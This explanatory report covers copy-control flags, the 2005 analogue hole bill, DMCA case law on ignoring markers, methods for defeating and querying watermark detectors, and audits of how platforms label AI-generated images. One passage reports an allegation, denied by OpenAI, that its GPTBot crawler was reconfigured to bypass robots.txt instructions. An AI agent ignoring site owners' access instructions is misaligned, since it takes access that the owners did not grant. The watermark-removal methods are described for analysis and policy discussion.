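The studios' broader request concerned the analogue hole. On 16 December 2005, Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced H.R. 4569, the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005*. The bill would have required almost every consumer device that converted analogue video to digital to detect and obey CGMS-A. It also covered computers and their graphics cards, which would have avoided the gap that had weakened the audio law.

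Devices would also have had to check for VEIL, short for Video Encoded Invisible Light, the picture watermark that Felten had discussed as a way to detect a lost flag. A table in the bill set out what a device should do with each combination:

| CGMS-A flag | VEIL watermark | What the device must do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | Nothing; the owner may record |
| Missing | Present | Treat the video as "copy never", because someone must have stripped the flag |
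| "Copy freely" | Missing | Nothing; the owner may record |
| "Copy freely" | Present | Treat the video as "copy never", because someone has probably tampered with the flag |
| "Copy once" | No need to check | Allow one generation of copies |
| "Copy no more" or "copy never" | No need to check | Block copying |

(The original has more rows for a further bit, which limited redistribution in the same way as the broadcast flag.) Under these rules, the recorder in the earlier time-base corrector example would have blocked the copy if the concert carried the watermark. The rules would also have blocked copying when the flag was lost by accident. If an old device in the chain dropped the flag from a programme marked "copy once", the viewer would have lost the single generation of copies that the owner had allowed.

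The bill let a device hold even a "copy never" programme for up to 90 minutes after receiving it, so that a viewer could pause a film, but the device then had to destroy the programme piece by piece. Recorders also had to resist tampering well enough that generally available tools could not defeat the protection and professional tools could do so only with difficulty, which was a stricter standard than the FCC's.

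The sponsors tried to protect home recording. The bill would have allowed "copy never" on discs, pay-per-view and on-demand programmes but not on ordinary subscription channels or broadcasts, so NBC could not lawfully have set it on *Medium*. But its penalties covered only violations of the device rules. A manufacturer risked damages of $200 to $2,500 per device, or up to five years in prison for a first wilful violation for profit. The bill gave no remedy to a viewer whose programme carried an unlawful restriction.

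Cookson's complaint to the Senate about unequal treatment was fair, and a law would have put the same duty on every manufacturer, but the duty would have applied only to new products sold in the United States. The bill exempted professional devices and any equipment sold before it took effect, including the unrestricted digitisers that Schoen had mentioned.

Critics focused on how the bill would affect manufacturers who had no interest in piracy. Felten asked the company that sold VEIL for its specification, because manufacturers would be legally required to follow it. In Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law*, he reported that the company would sell it to him for $10,000 if he promised not to discuss its contents with anyone. The offer covered only the detector, and the company would not disclose how the encoder put the watermark into video. Felten argued that without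 these details nobody could estimate how much the law would add to the price of a television, or how often the detector would mistakenly block lawful copying. He also wondered whether members of Congress could read the specification.

His objection applies to any mandatory watermark that depends on secrecy. A secret design may make a watermark harder to erase than a public label such as CGMS-A, but it also prevents the public from examining a rule that the law requires manufacturers to follow. Felten told a reader that the bill would outlaw open-source recording software, whose users can read and change the code. The tamper-resistance rules are as much a reason for this as the secrecy, because anyone could delete the code that checks for the flag.

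EFF raised a more basic doubt about whether VEIL would work. Nobody had independently tested it as copy protection, and its main use until then had been in a series of Batman toys. If VEIL became "materially ineffective", the bill allowed the Patent and Trademark Office to order improvements, but only to the same underlying technology, and the Office had to allow for a manufacturing cycle of about 18 months. Devices in the shops could therefore have remained vulnerable long after someone published a way to remove the watermark.

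The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, which Sensenbrenner chaired. The bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2007.

### Whether ignoring a flag is "circumvention"

Copyright owners could also argue that a manufacturer who ignored a flag already broke the DMCA. The Act protects a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, meaning that in ordinary operation people need information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. To circumvent such a measure is to descramble or decrypt the work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. A device that ignores a flag avoids it in the everyday sense, but the argument also requires the flag to count as a protected measure.

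In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. Streambox, Inc.* (2000), a federal judge in Seattle considered a copy flag used together with an authentication check. The plaintiff, RealNetworks, made software for streaming music and video. Each file contained a "Copy Switch", data recording whether the owner allowed viewers to save a copy, and RealNetworks' own player obeyed it. RealNetworks' servers sent a file only after the player completed an authentication sequence called the "Secret Handshake". Streambox sold the Streambox VCR, a program that imitated the handshake, received the stream and saved a copy regardless of the Copy Switch setting.

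Streambox argued that the no-mandate clause excused it from responding to the Copy Switch. The judge replied that the clause does not protect products that are otherwise circumvention tools, because any maker of such a tool could then say it had merely chosen not to respond. Imitating the handshake was enough by itself to make Streambox liable. Streambox also argued that the switch was ineffective because listeners could record the sound from their speakers. The judge held that the switch still had legal protection because it limited people's ability to make perfect digital copies.

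The ruling treated the Copy Switch as a protective measure only "in conjunction with" the handshake. RealNetworks itself sold another program in the case, GetRight, which could download RealNetworks-format files from ordinary web servers. Every such file contained a Copy Switch, but ordinary servers required no handshake, and the judge found that GetRight did not circumvent anything. The ruling was a preliminary order, in which the judge assessed who would probably win at a trial.

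Five years later a court considered a flag that was not behind any access control. Computer fonts in the TrueType format contain "embedding bits", which indicate whether and on what terms the font's owner allows people to include it in documents. Agfa Monotype owned thousands of fonts and claimed that Adobe's Acrobat software disregarded these bits. In a 2002 message on Politech, a mailing list about technology and politics, Agfa Monotype had argued that embedding bits were "technological measures" under the DMCA.

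Leinenweber (2005) disagreed in *Agfa Monotype Corp. v. Adobe Systems, Inc*. The judge contrasted embedding bits with measures that require a password or an authorisation sequence, and described an embedding bit as "a passive entity that does nothing by itself". The same description fits the two bits of CGMS-A. The decision's key passages appear in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which relied on them in a later case.

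OpenAI cited the font case in its defence against Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and other websites. Ziff Davis had used robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated programs called crawlers should leave alone. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, ignored these instructions and copied articles to train AI models. OpenAI denied this, but the judge had to assume it was true to decide whether the claim could succeed.

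Stein (2025) dismissed the circumvention claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler could reach the articles just by "impertinently disregarding the request". Even if robots.txt had controlled access, ignoring it would not have been circumvention, which requires an action that disables the measure, like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

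Ziff Davis tried again with more detailed allegations. It alleged that reputable companies build their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use the files, then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass them when compliance got in the way of its work. On 18 December Stein refused to allow the amended claim. The files affect a crawler only if its maker chooses to read and follow them, even if most makers do. Ziff Davis's argument had some appeal, since a company that publicly invites others to rely on a marker and then abandons it does mislead them, but the anti-circumvention rules protect locks and do not cover broken promises.

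The judge also addressed a 2007 Pennsylvania case that had gone the other way. The court there accepted robots.txt as a protective measure because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, obeyed the file and blocked its visitors from seeing the pages concerned. Both cases involved the same kind of file, but in Pennsylvania a third party ran the checker and visitors could not switch it off, whereas with GPTBot the company that wanted the content also decided whether to check. The Pennsylvania court had stressed that it was not making a general rule about robots.txt.

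These are trial-court rulings, which other courts need not follow, and none concerned CGMS-A. By their reasoning, a capture card that saves the visible picture and never reads line 20 resembles GetRight or GPTBot, and its maker has a strong defence. A device that imitated a certified recorder to get video through a 5C connection would resemble the Streambox VCR. Equipment that erases a flag is harder to classify. "Remove" is one of the acts the DMCA lists, but the Act protects the flag from removal only if it qualifies as a protective measure.

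Other parts of the law may still apply when someone ignores or erases a marker. In the December 2025 ruling, Stein let Ziff Davis continue with claims under section 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. A plaintiff must show, among other things, that the defendant knew or had reason to know that the removal would assist or hide copyright infringement. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling on robots.txt addressed only section 1201 and so left the most important questions about the files open. Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI infringed its copyrights by copying its articles did not depend on the robots.txt files.

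## Watermarks hidden in the picture, and who holds the detector

Several years before the studios raised the analogue hole with Congress, the engineers who designed copy protection for DVDs proposed solving the problem of the lost flag by hiding the copy state in the picture itself, as an invisible watermark. Equipment that discards the blanking interval still has to pass on the picture, so the watermark would survive an analogue cable, a capture card and a change of file format. A compliant recorder could then detect it.

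### Why the copy state moved into the picture

Film studios, electronics makers and computer companies formed the Copy Protection Technical Working Group in 1996. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes the system the group was designing. A DVD already held the copy state as two bits in the header of the video data, but those bits did not survive conversion to an analogue signal, and anyone could strip them from the file. Computer companies also did not want the responsibility of passing them on. In 1997 the group asked for watermark proposals, and eleven companies responded. By 1999 two joint proposals remained, and Bloom, Cox and their colleagues worked for companies on both sides.

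A watermark let a recorder refuse to copy a marked film ("record control"). It also let a player refuse to play a film marked "copy never" from a recordable disc ("playback control"), because a legitimate copy would be on a factory-pressed disc. In *The "Ticket" Concept for Copy Control Based on Embedded Signalling* (1998), Linnartz explained that both checks were wanted because pirates can easily modify their own recorders but not their customers' players.

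The detector had to be cheap, so drive manufacturers wanted it to fit on unused silicon in their existing chips, which allowed about 30,000 logic gates and no memory for storing a whole frame. It also had to almost never raise false alarms. Bloom and colleagues imagined a couple who could never watch their wedding video, and a Super Bowl that nobody could record because part of it happened to resemble the watermark. Google's researchers compared image watermarks at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would be far too high here. A two-hour film has about 216,000 frames, so a detector that judged each frame separately at that rate would flag about 216 of them by mistake.

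Moving the mark into the picture made "copy once" harder to implement. A compliant recorder has to change that state to "copy no more", which is easy with two bits but hard with a watermark, because every recorder would need a watermark embedder. That would be expensive, and it would give anyone who wanted to study an embedder access to one.

Linnartz's solution kept the watermark and added a *ticket*, a number that permits a limited number of uses. It uses a one-way function F, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The publisher picks a random number T, computes W = F(F(F(T))), and hides W in the film as the watermark. The original disc carries T in a place that ordinary drives do not let their owners read. When the disc plays, the player sends out F(T). The recorder checks that two more applications of F give W, then writes F(F(T)) on the copy. A player that reads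 the copy applies F once more, gets W and plays the film. If someone tries to copy the copy, the recorder receives W instead of F(T) and refuses. The copier cannot in practice work back from F(F(T)) to T to restore the original ticket.

The ticket also changes what a dishonest user gains by stripping metadata. With CGMS-A, a missing flag means that the owner may record. Here the watermark restricts copying and the ticket permits it, so nobody may copy a film that has lost its ticket. The scheme still had weaknesses. An attacker could save a ticket and attach it to a later copy. Like the CGMS-A flag, the ticket was also metadata, which every broadcaster and converter box would have to preserve. Bloom and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how serious that was.

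### The correlation detector

The simplest kind of watermark detector compares a picture with a fixed pattern. Suppose that a picture has N pixels with brightness values x₁ to x_N, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and that the pattern assigns each pixel a weight w of +1 or −1. The detector computes

D(x) = (1/N) × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

and declares the picture marked if D exceeds a threshold. The bright and dark areas of an ordinary picture have no connection with the pattern, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and D stays close to zero. To embed the mark, the publisher makes the pixels with weight +1 slightly brighter and those with weight −1 slightly darker, which raises D.

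For a grey patch of four pixels, each with the value 100, the pattern w = (+1, −1, +1, −1) gives D = 0. The publisher marks the patch by adding 4w, which changes it to x = (104, 96, 104, 96) and raises D to (104 − 96 + 104 − 96)/4 = 4. A recorder with a threshold of 2 then finds the mark and blocks the copy.

### Scrambling the picture before the check

Ingemar Cox and Linnartz showed in a 1998 paper, which Schoen quotes, that a user can defeat such a recorder without removing the mark. The user turns the picture into its negative before recording it, by replacing each value x with 255 − x. The patch becomes (151, 159, 151, 159), and D = (151 − 159 + 151 − 159)/4 = −4, which is below the threshold, so the recorder makes the copy. On playback the user inverts the picture again and gets back the patch the publisher sent, (104, 96, 104, 96), with the watermark intact. Inverting any picture reverses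 the sign of D if the pattern has equal numbers of +1s and −1s.

A recorder could catch this with a two-sided test, which also treats a strongly negative D as a mark. The user can respond with a keyed scramble, which inverts only the pixels on a secret list. If the list names the first two pixels, the patch becomes (151, 159, 104, 96) and D is exactly 0, so either test treats the picture as unmarked. With only four pixels, some lists fail, but an ordinary television frame has hundreds of thousands, and over that many pixels a random list makes the mark's contributions nearly cancel. The user needs to know the list but not the watermark pattern.

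Schoen applied the argument to the analogue inputs of personal computers. The user would scramble the signal while it was still analogue, so that it registered as static on the detector, let the computer digitise it, and then unscramble the file in software. He pointed out that engineers had scrambled analogue signals with keys since the Second World War, when the SIGSALY system protected speech with pairs of identical phonograph records of random noise. Some analogue scrambling methods might reduce picture quality, but he knew of no argument that scrambling must do so.

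Designers assume that nobody will make a film unwatchable to get it past a detector, but a user who can reverse the damage can distort the film as much as necessary. A stronger watermark therefore does not help, and Schoen regarded the attack as a limit on what watermarks are suitable for. Cox and Linnartz suggested a recorder that accepts only recognised video formats, but conceded that this would severely restrict what people could store on it. Linnartz added that a pirate could evade this restriction by hiding one film inside the data of another. Banning scrambling devices would also be awkward, because their makers could say that the devices protect privacy. Bloom and colleagues gave the example of parents who want to stop their children from watching something.

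The attack requires the user to control both the signal going into the checker and the signal coming out. A person with a home recorder controls both, but a person who posts an AI-generated picture on a public platform controls only the file going in, because the platform passes that file on to an audience that has no key to unscramble it. If the poster scrambles the picture, the audience sees a scrambled picture. To convince strangers, the poster has to upload the picture unscrambled, and the platform's detector also receives it that way.

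Scrambling works again when the sender and recipients cooperate. A group that shares pirated films could pass scrambled copies through a service that scans files, and each member's software would restore the picture. The method offers little to someone who makes political fakes, because recipients who install a descrambler to view them hardly need a label to know that something is odd. It could still help an intermediary who receives the scrambled file, restores it, and shows it to strangers on a website that does not check for marks.

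Control over the machine also determined where the DVD engineers could place the detector in a computer. If the detector is in the disc drive, pirated video never leaves the drive, but the drive must recognise video data, and a modified driver program can hinder this by requesting the data in a jumbled order. If the detector is in the playback software, it can share the software's resources and may be more powerful, but the owner can install a second program without a detector and use that for pirated discs. Bloom and colleagues hoped that patent licences would keep manufacturers from selling players that combined both kinds of equipment, but admitted that this was "impossible to enforce in a PC environment".

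### What a detector reveals to the person who holds it

Every compliant recorder needs a detector, so its owner can experiment by checking which pictures trigger it. Security researchers call a device that can be queried this way an *oracle*. Linnartz wanted a watermark that anyone could detect and only the publisher could erase, but wrote in 1998 that no one had found one.

The risk is greatest if an attacker can open the device and read the pattern. With the four-pixel patch, subtracting four times the pattern returns every pixel to 100 and removes the mark completely. Manufacturers therefore planned to seal the detector inside a tamper-resistant chip. But an attacker can still see the chip's output, and Linnartz and a colleague had shown that each output can reveal up to one bit of information about the secret. Once a copy's score is close to the threshold, a tiny change may switch the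 result from "marked" to "unmarked", which shows that the change went against the pattern. In the example, four well-chosen tests would reveal all four weights.

A full-sized frame would take far more tests, but the owner of a recorder can run them at home for weeks without the manufacturer ever knowing. A company that keeps the detector on its own server can limit queries, require an account and look for suspicious series of nearly identical files. It can also answer only yes or no, which reveals less than a numerical score.

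Some researchers hoped to solve the problem with separate keys, as in digital signatures. A secret key would embed the mark, and the detector would contain a different one. In *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, Miller examined two such systems and found that attackers could defeat both using only the information in the detector. They didn't need to learn how the publisher had embedded the mark, because they could search for a similar picture that the detector would classify as unmarked. Miller also observed that access to a detector made removal much easier in every known system.

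An invisibly watermarked picture always has an acceptable unmarked neighbour, because the original looks the same and has no mark. A public detector is therefore safe only if finding such a neighbour takes an impractical amount of computing. Miller sketched detectors that might achieve this, such as one whose score has so many local minima above the threshold that someone lowering it step by step would nearly always get stuck in one. As of 2002, nobody had built a detector like this that worked.

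### The SDMI challenge

The music industry ran a public experiment with a watermark detector in 2000. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, wanted portable players to screen the songs that people loaded onto them. A player would reject a watermarked song that had been compressed, since compression suggested that it had come from the internet. Such a screen can combine a *robust* watermark, which survives ordinary processing and identifies the song as protected, with a *fragile* one, which breaks when the file is compressed.

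From 15 September to 8 October, SDMI invited the public to break six technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, it published one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Entrants had to remove the mark from the second song without changing how it sounded. They could submit attempts to an online oracle to find out whether a file met both conditions, but SDMI gave them no description of the watermark or the detector.

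Craver, McGregor and colleagues, mostly from Princeton and Rice universities, reported in *Reading Between the Lines* that they had defeated all four watermarks, and messages from the oracles confirmed it. Using standard signal-processing methods, they compared the marked and unmarked versions of a song to learn how the watermark changed it, then disrupted that feature in the other song. For one of the four watermarks, SDMI's own expert listeners also judged the sound quality acceptable. For another, the team's analysis led them to a patent that appeared to describe the scheme. They took this as an illustration of Kerckhoffs's criterion, the principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

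The experiment is somewhat weaker evidence about oracles than it may appear. The team learned most from the paired songs and used the oracle mainly to confirm results, so the challenge does not show what an attacker could do with the detector alone. They also had only three weeks. But they argued that SDMI gave entrants less information than a real infringer would have, who could buy a compliant player and take it apart.

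SDMI offered a small payment to successful entrants who agreed never to discuss their findings, but the team declined it so that they could publish. On 9 April 2001 the SDMI Foundation's counsel, Matthew Oppenheim, warned the team that publishing their findings might lead to legal action under the DMCA, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. The team had planned to present the paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh on 26 April. Instead, Felten told the audience of the team's disappointment in a statement with the same title as the paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (Felten 2001). The paper appeared at a security conference that August.

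Schoen used the affair to argue that nobody can judge a watermark from its vendor's claims. Companies had evaluated a proposed DVD watermark under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. He contrasted this with the US government's competition to choose a new encryption standard, in which entrants had to publish their designs and researchers around the world looked for flaws. Publication may help attackers, but the SDMI entrants had succeeded in three weeks without any documentation.

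### Public detectors in 2026

Companies that generate AI images now face the same conflict between letting people check for a mark and protecting it from attackers. Young and colleagues distinguish private detectors for a company's own staff, restricted ones for selected partners such as journalists and platforms, and public ones. They warn that public detectors expose watermarks to oracle attacks, and advise companies to add safeguards before releasing one, such as several watermarks or unique keys. An attacker who learns one key would then damage only part of the system.

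Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have called for public detectors. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human-rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and makers of AI avatars and music, and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies did not appear to offer a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image the company's own AI tool had produced.

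These failures are more basic than an oracle attack. A person who wants to pass off an AI picture as real doesn't need to probe a detector that does not exist or that misses unaltered pictures. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the main detectors that summer and found gaps in each:

| Company | What the detector looks for | Reported gaps |
|---|---|---|
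| Google | SynthID watermark in images, audio and video from Google's tools | Missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image; may fail after heavy compression or editing |
| OpenAI | SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata in images and audio | Did not accept video; misses content made before OpenAI adopted watermarks |
| Meta | Meta's own Content Seal watermark | Missed some of Meta's images after cropping, in tests by Reuters |
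| TikTok | C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks from ByteDance's tools | May fail if someone has stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, according to TikTok |

Meta told Reuters that its tool was a preview and that its mark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping might remove it. The reports about Meta and Google describe individual failures and give no failure rate, so they do not contradict the companies' claims that the marks usually survive ordinary processing. They show, however, that a negative result from a detector means little. The photo that Google's detector missed is also a small example of the analogue hole. Google designed SynthID to survive screenshots, which copy the pixels exactly, but a photograph adds glare, a tilted angle and the pattern of the screen.

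Nvidia's detector instead looks for statistical traces of AI generation in any video and needs no watermark. It scores every frame as well as the whole video, which helps a journalist find the altered part but would also help someone trying to remove the traces. Nvidia intends it for newsrooms and content moderators, although the public can try a demonstration version. EBU Spotlight got mixed results with it.

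### Removing a mark without a detector

Restricting access to detectors protects a watermark only from attackers who need a detector. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain conditions attackers do not need one. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality, and shows that no generative model can have a strong watermark if the attacker has two tools. One judges whether a candidate is still a good response to the original prompt. The other makes small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and could eventually lead from one good response to almost any other.

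An attacker with both tools keeps making changes and discards those that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is almost unrelated to the starting point, so it is no more likely to contain the mark than any other good response. A detector that rarely flags unmarked content will therefore rarely flag it. The proof holds even if the company keeps both the detector and the key secret.

The proof is less damaging to some watermarks than to others, because the final result only has to be a good response to the same prompt and may be a quite different picture. That suits someone who wants any convincing photograph of an explosion, but it is useless to someone copying a particular film and of limited use to someone who has put work into one specific fake. It is also unclear how well current tools meet the proof's conditions, because automatic judges of quality make mistakes and a random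 walk through all the good pictures could take a very long time.

Experiments suggest that attackers can often do better than this and keep the picture they started with. Researchers held a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, to remove invisible watermarks from images. Young and colleagues report that the winning entry removed the marks almost perfectly with minimal loss of quality, and they cite a study that achieved similar results with watermarks in speech. They conclude that skilled attackers can still remove the best invisible marks, and that California's standard of "extraordinarily difficult to remove" is not technically feasible. They are even more pessimistic about text, where paraphrasing, by hand or with a tool, can defeat every watermarking method and detection is less accurate on short passages.

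Some people may remove a watermark without meaning to. Many AI image editors use *diffusion*, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses a neural network to reconstruct a clean version that follows the user's instructions. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, argue that this process weakens faint watermarks even when the user only wants to change the lighting. The network has learned what natural pictures look like and tends to smooth away anything that does not fit, including a watermark.

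Adding noise does not by itself erase a simple mark, so most of the damage must come from the reconstruction, when the network replaces the fine detail with its own. Suppose that the editor adds so much noise that only half of the original signal's power remains. The mark shrinks from four brightness levels to about 2.8, while the noise in each pixel is typically about 90 levels. But the correlation detector averages over all 345,600 pixels in the frame (720 by 480), which reduces the noise in D to about 0.15, so a mark of 2.8 would still stand out clearly. Marks that carry a long message, or that must survive cropping, have less margin against noise.

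The argument that diffusion editing destroys watermarks is better developed than the evidence for it. The results tables in Qi and colleagues' paper all contain hypothetical values, so they cannot show how often this happens. Young and colleagues cite a separate 2025 paper reporting that diffusion editing can break robust watermarks, but two of its authors also worked on the 2026 paper. Designers can include such edits when they train a watermark, or build the mark into the process that generates the image. Either approach may need frequent updates as editing tools change.

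An invisible watermark can also help recover a lost Content Credential, even if a skilled attacker could remove the watermark. Companies can embed an identifier that points to a stored copy of the file's signed credential. If a platform's software strips the credential while resizing a picture, a checker can read the identifier from the pixels and retrieve the copy. Young and colleagues recommend this combination. They expect it to help with accidental losses and amateur attackers, but the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat even the best version.

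## How platforms read AI provenance labels, and how often they act on them

A person who posts a fake on social media cannot swap the platform's checker for one that ignores the marks, as the owner of a DVD recorder could. But the platform still has to receive the marks, look for them and show viewers what it found. Since October 2025, journalists and academics have tested this by posting AI-generated files with their marks intact. Among the tests that used more than one file, Instagram labelled 82% of the files in one test, and no other platform labelled more than about two-thirds in any test.

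### One picture's path from generator to feed

When a user asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a flooded high street, OpenAI adds Google's SynthID watermark to the pixels and a signed C2PA manifest to the file, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The software has to embed the watermark before it signs the manifest, because the manifest contains a hash that would no longer match if the pixels changed.

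Some generators don't attach a manifest. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked 17 images and videos from ten popular tools with four free verification services. They found machine-readable marks in 15. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible logo. Meta AI's picture had plain metadata but no manifest, and the files from the Chinese tool Kling had metadata in another format. A platform that looks only for manifests would miss all of these files, even though nobody had tampered with them.

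How the user then saves the picture affects whether its provenance data survives. For The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a journalist saved a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the file's Content Credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" removed them. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because the device creates a new file from what is on the screen, but the SynthID watermark usually survives.

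Cropping can damage both the manifest and the watermark. An editing program that doesn't support Content Credentials may delete the manifest or leave it with a hash that no longer matches the image. The watermark may become too weak to detect. In a Reuters test, Meta's detector recognised all 40 original images but only 45% of them after cropping, according to a press release from AI or Not (2026), which sells a competing detector.

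When the user posts the picture from a phone, the platform rarely shows viewers the exact file it receives. It makes compressed copies in several sizes so that feeds load quickly, and it often copies only the picture and drops everything else, including the manifest. Copying the manifest too would not be enough, because it would not match the compressed file. To preserve the provenance, the platform has to read the manifest before converting the picture, store the result, and sign a new manifest for each copy with its own certificate. If the phone app compresses the picture before sending it, the manifest may be lost before the picture reaches the platform's servers.

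A platform can look for a manifest, for plain metadata such as IPTC's "Digital Source Type" field, or for a watermark, though it cannot read a rival's watermark unless the rival shares a detector. It can also keep records of what its own AI tools produce, or use a *classifier*, a program trained to recognise AI-generated pictures by their appearance. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the published policies of 40 platforms and found nine that mentioned relying on marks added when the content was made. Pinterest said it also used classifiers for pictures with no obvious markers.

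If the software finds no mark, the platform normally shows the picture without a label. OpenAI's verification tool gives no verdict in that case, since someone or something may have removed the marks. A feed has no way to show "unknown" on every post, so a missing mark works much like missing CGMS-A data on line 20, which a compliant recorder treated as permission to record.

A platform that finds a mark may still not show users the result. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe and helped to develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally. Others put some labels where viewers are less likely to see them. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected thousands of posts in August 2026 and found that viewers could see the label directly on 82% of the labelled YouTube videos and 60% of the labelled Instagram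 ones, but had to open the description on the rest. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly.

A viewer may download a picture and post it on another platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the platforms where possible and found most of the original marks gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own label to the downloaded file, both as metadata and as a Content Credential. The other platforms might correctly label a picture for their own viewers but provide a download with much less for the next platform to detect.

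### What happened when auditors posted marked files

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported a test with a single Sora video. The journalists confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and included the words "Created using Generative AI", then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and its label, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in the description and did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials, so viewers could not check the clip's origin themselves.

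A test of one video cannot show how often any platform labels AI content, but this one did rule out missing credentials as an explanation for a missing label. The file had its credentials when the journalists uploaded it, and they included the name of the company that made the video. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so their failure to label this clip did not break a specific commitment.

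Indicator published a larger audit later that month. Over three weeks its staff posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said, without allowing Indicator to quote them, that labelling was still a work in progress.

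In March 2026, Indicator repeated its test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share than before. Google's tools were also adding C2PA metadata more consistently, so platforms had more metadata to detect. Even LinkedIn and Pinterest, which tied for the highest rate, failed to label a third of the content.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after new transparency rules took effect in the European Union. They asked each of the ten tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Three of the tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. The team posted all of them to Instagram, TikTok and X from an empty account, posted the eight videos to YouTube as well, and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms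 had labelled 36 of the 59 posts, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss, but the two columns are not a controlled comparison. Indicator used many files from three companies, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used one or two files from each of ten tools. In the smaller study, a single success or failure moves a platform's score by 6 to 13 percentage points. Rijsbosch and colleagues also posted everything from one account in a short period, which may have affected the results.

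Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts run with AI agents, in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. In their own larger collection a year later, creators had added only about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had added the rest. The two studies cover different accounts, but platforms seem to have taken over much of the labelling they used to leave to creators.

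Platforms also label some content that has no mark they can read. Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video in the September test, probably with the help of classifiers. Excluding Luma's files gives a better measure of how well platforms read marks. The remaining 15 files produced 52 posts, and the platforms labelled 34 of them, or 65%. They missed the other 18, although the researchers had found marks in all of those files with free tools that the platforms could also have used.

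### Incompatible formats

Much of the failure in March 2026 came from companies recording the same fact in different ways. IPTC (2026) analysed the results. All three generators use its vocabulary, but Meta AI writes "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google write the term inside a signed C2PA manifest. OpenAI and Google also use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's version is more complex.

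Each platform could read some of these forms:

| Platform | Meta AI's plain metadata | OpenAI's manifest | Google's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Some images recognised | Apparently not read | Apparently not read |
| LinkedIn | Not read | Read | Read |
| Pinterest | Read | Read | Not read |

IPTC inferred these differences from which files received labels, since the platforms don't publish their code. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because each recognised everything from two of the three companies, though not the same two. CGMS-A recorders had the same trouble with flags on different video lines.

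IPTC recommended that every AI company write the information in both places. This would take little effort and would help at once, because platforms would not need to change anything. It would not help on platforms that read neither form, or on those whose upload service strips metadata before checking for it.

Indicator found that the same platform could label a picture or leave it unlabelled, depending partly on which device had uploaded it. This would happen if a phone app converted the picture before sending it while a desktop browser sent the original. A platform can correct the fault only if it tests every upload route.

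By September some of these gaps had closed. Instagram labelled files from OpenAI, Grok and Runway, all of which carried C2PA manifests, so it had probably begun to read them. But other gaps had appeared or come to light. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, and it labelled Adobe's video but not Adobe's image. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although it had recognised all of OpenAI's content in March. Kling's two files, which had unusual metadata, received only one label in seven uploads, from TikTok. These results come from single files and may reflect temporary faults, but a viewer can't tell when a fault is the reason a post has no label.

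### Failures without an adversary

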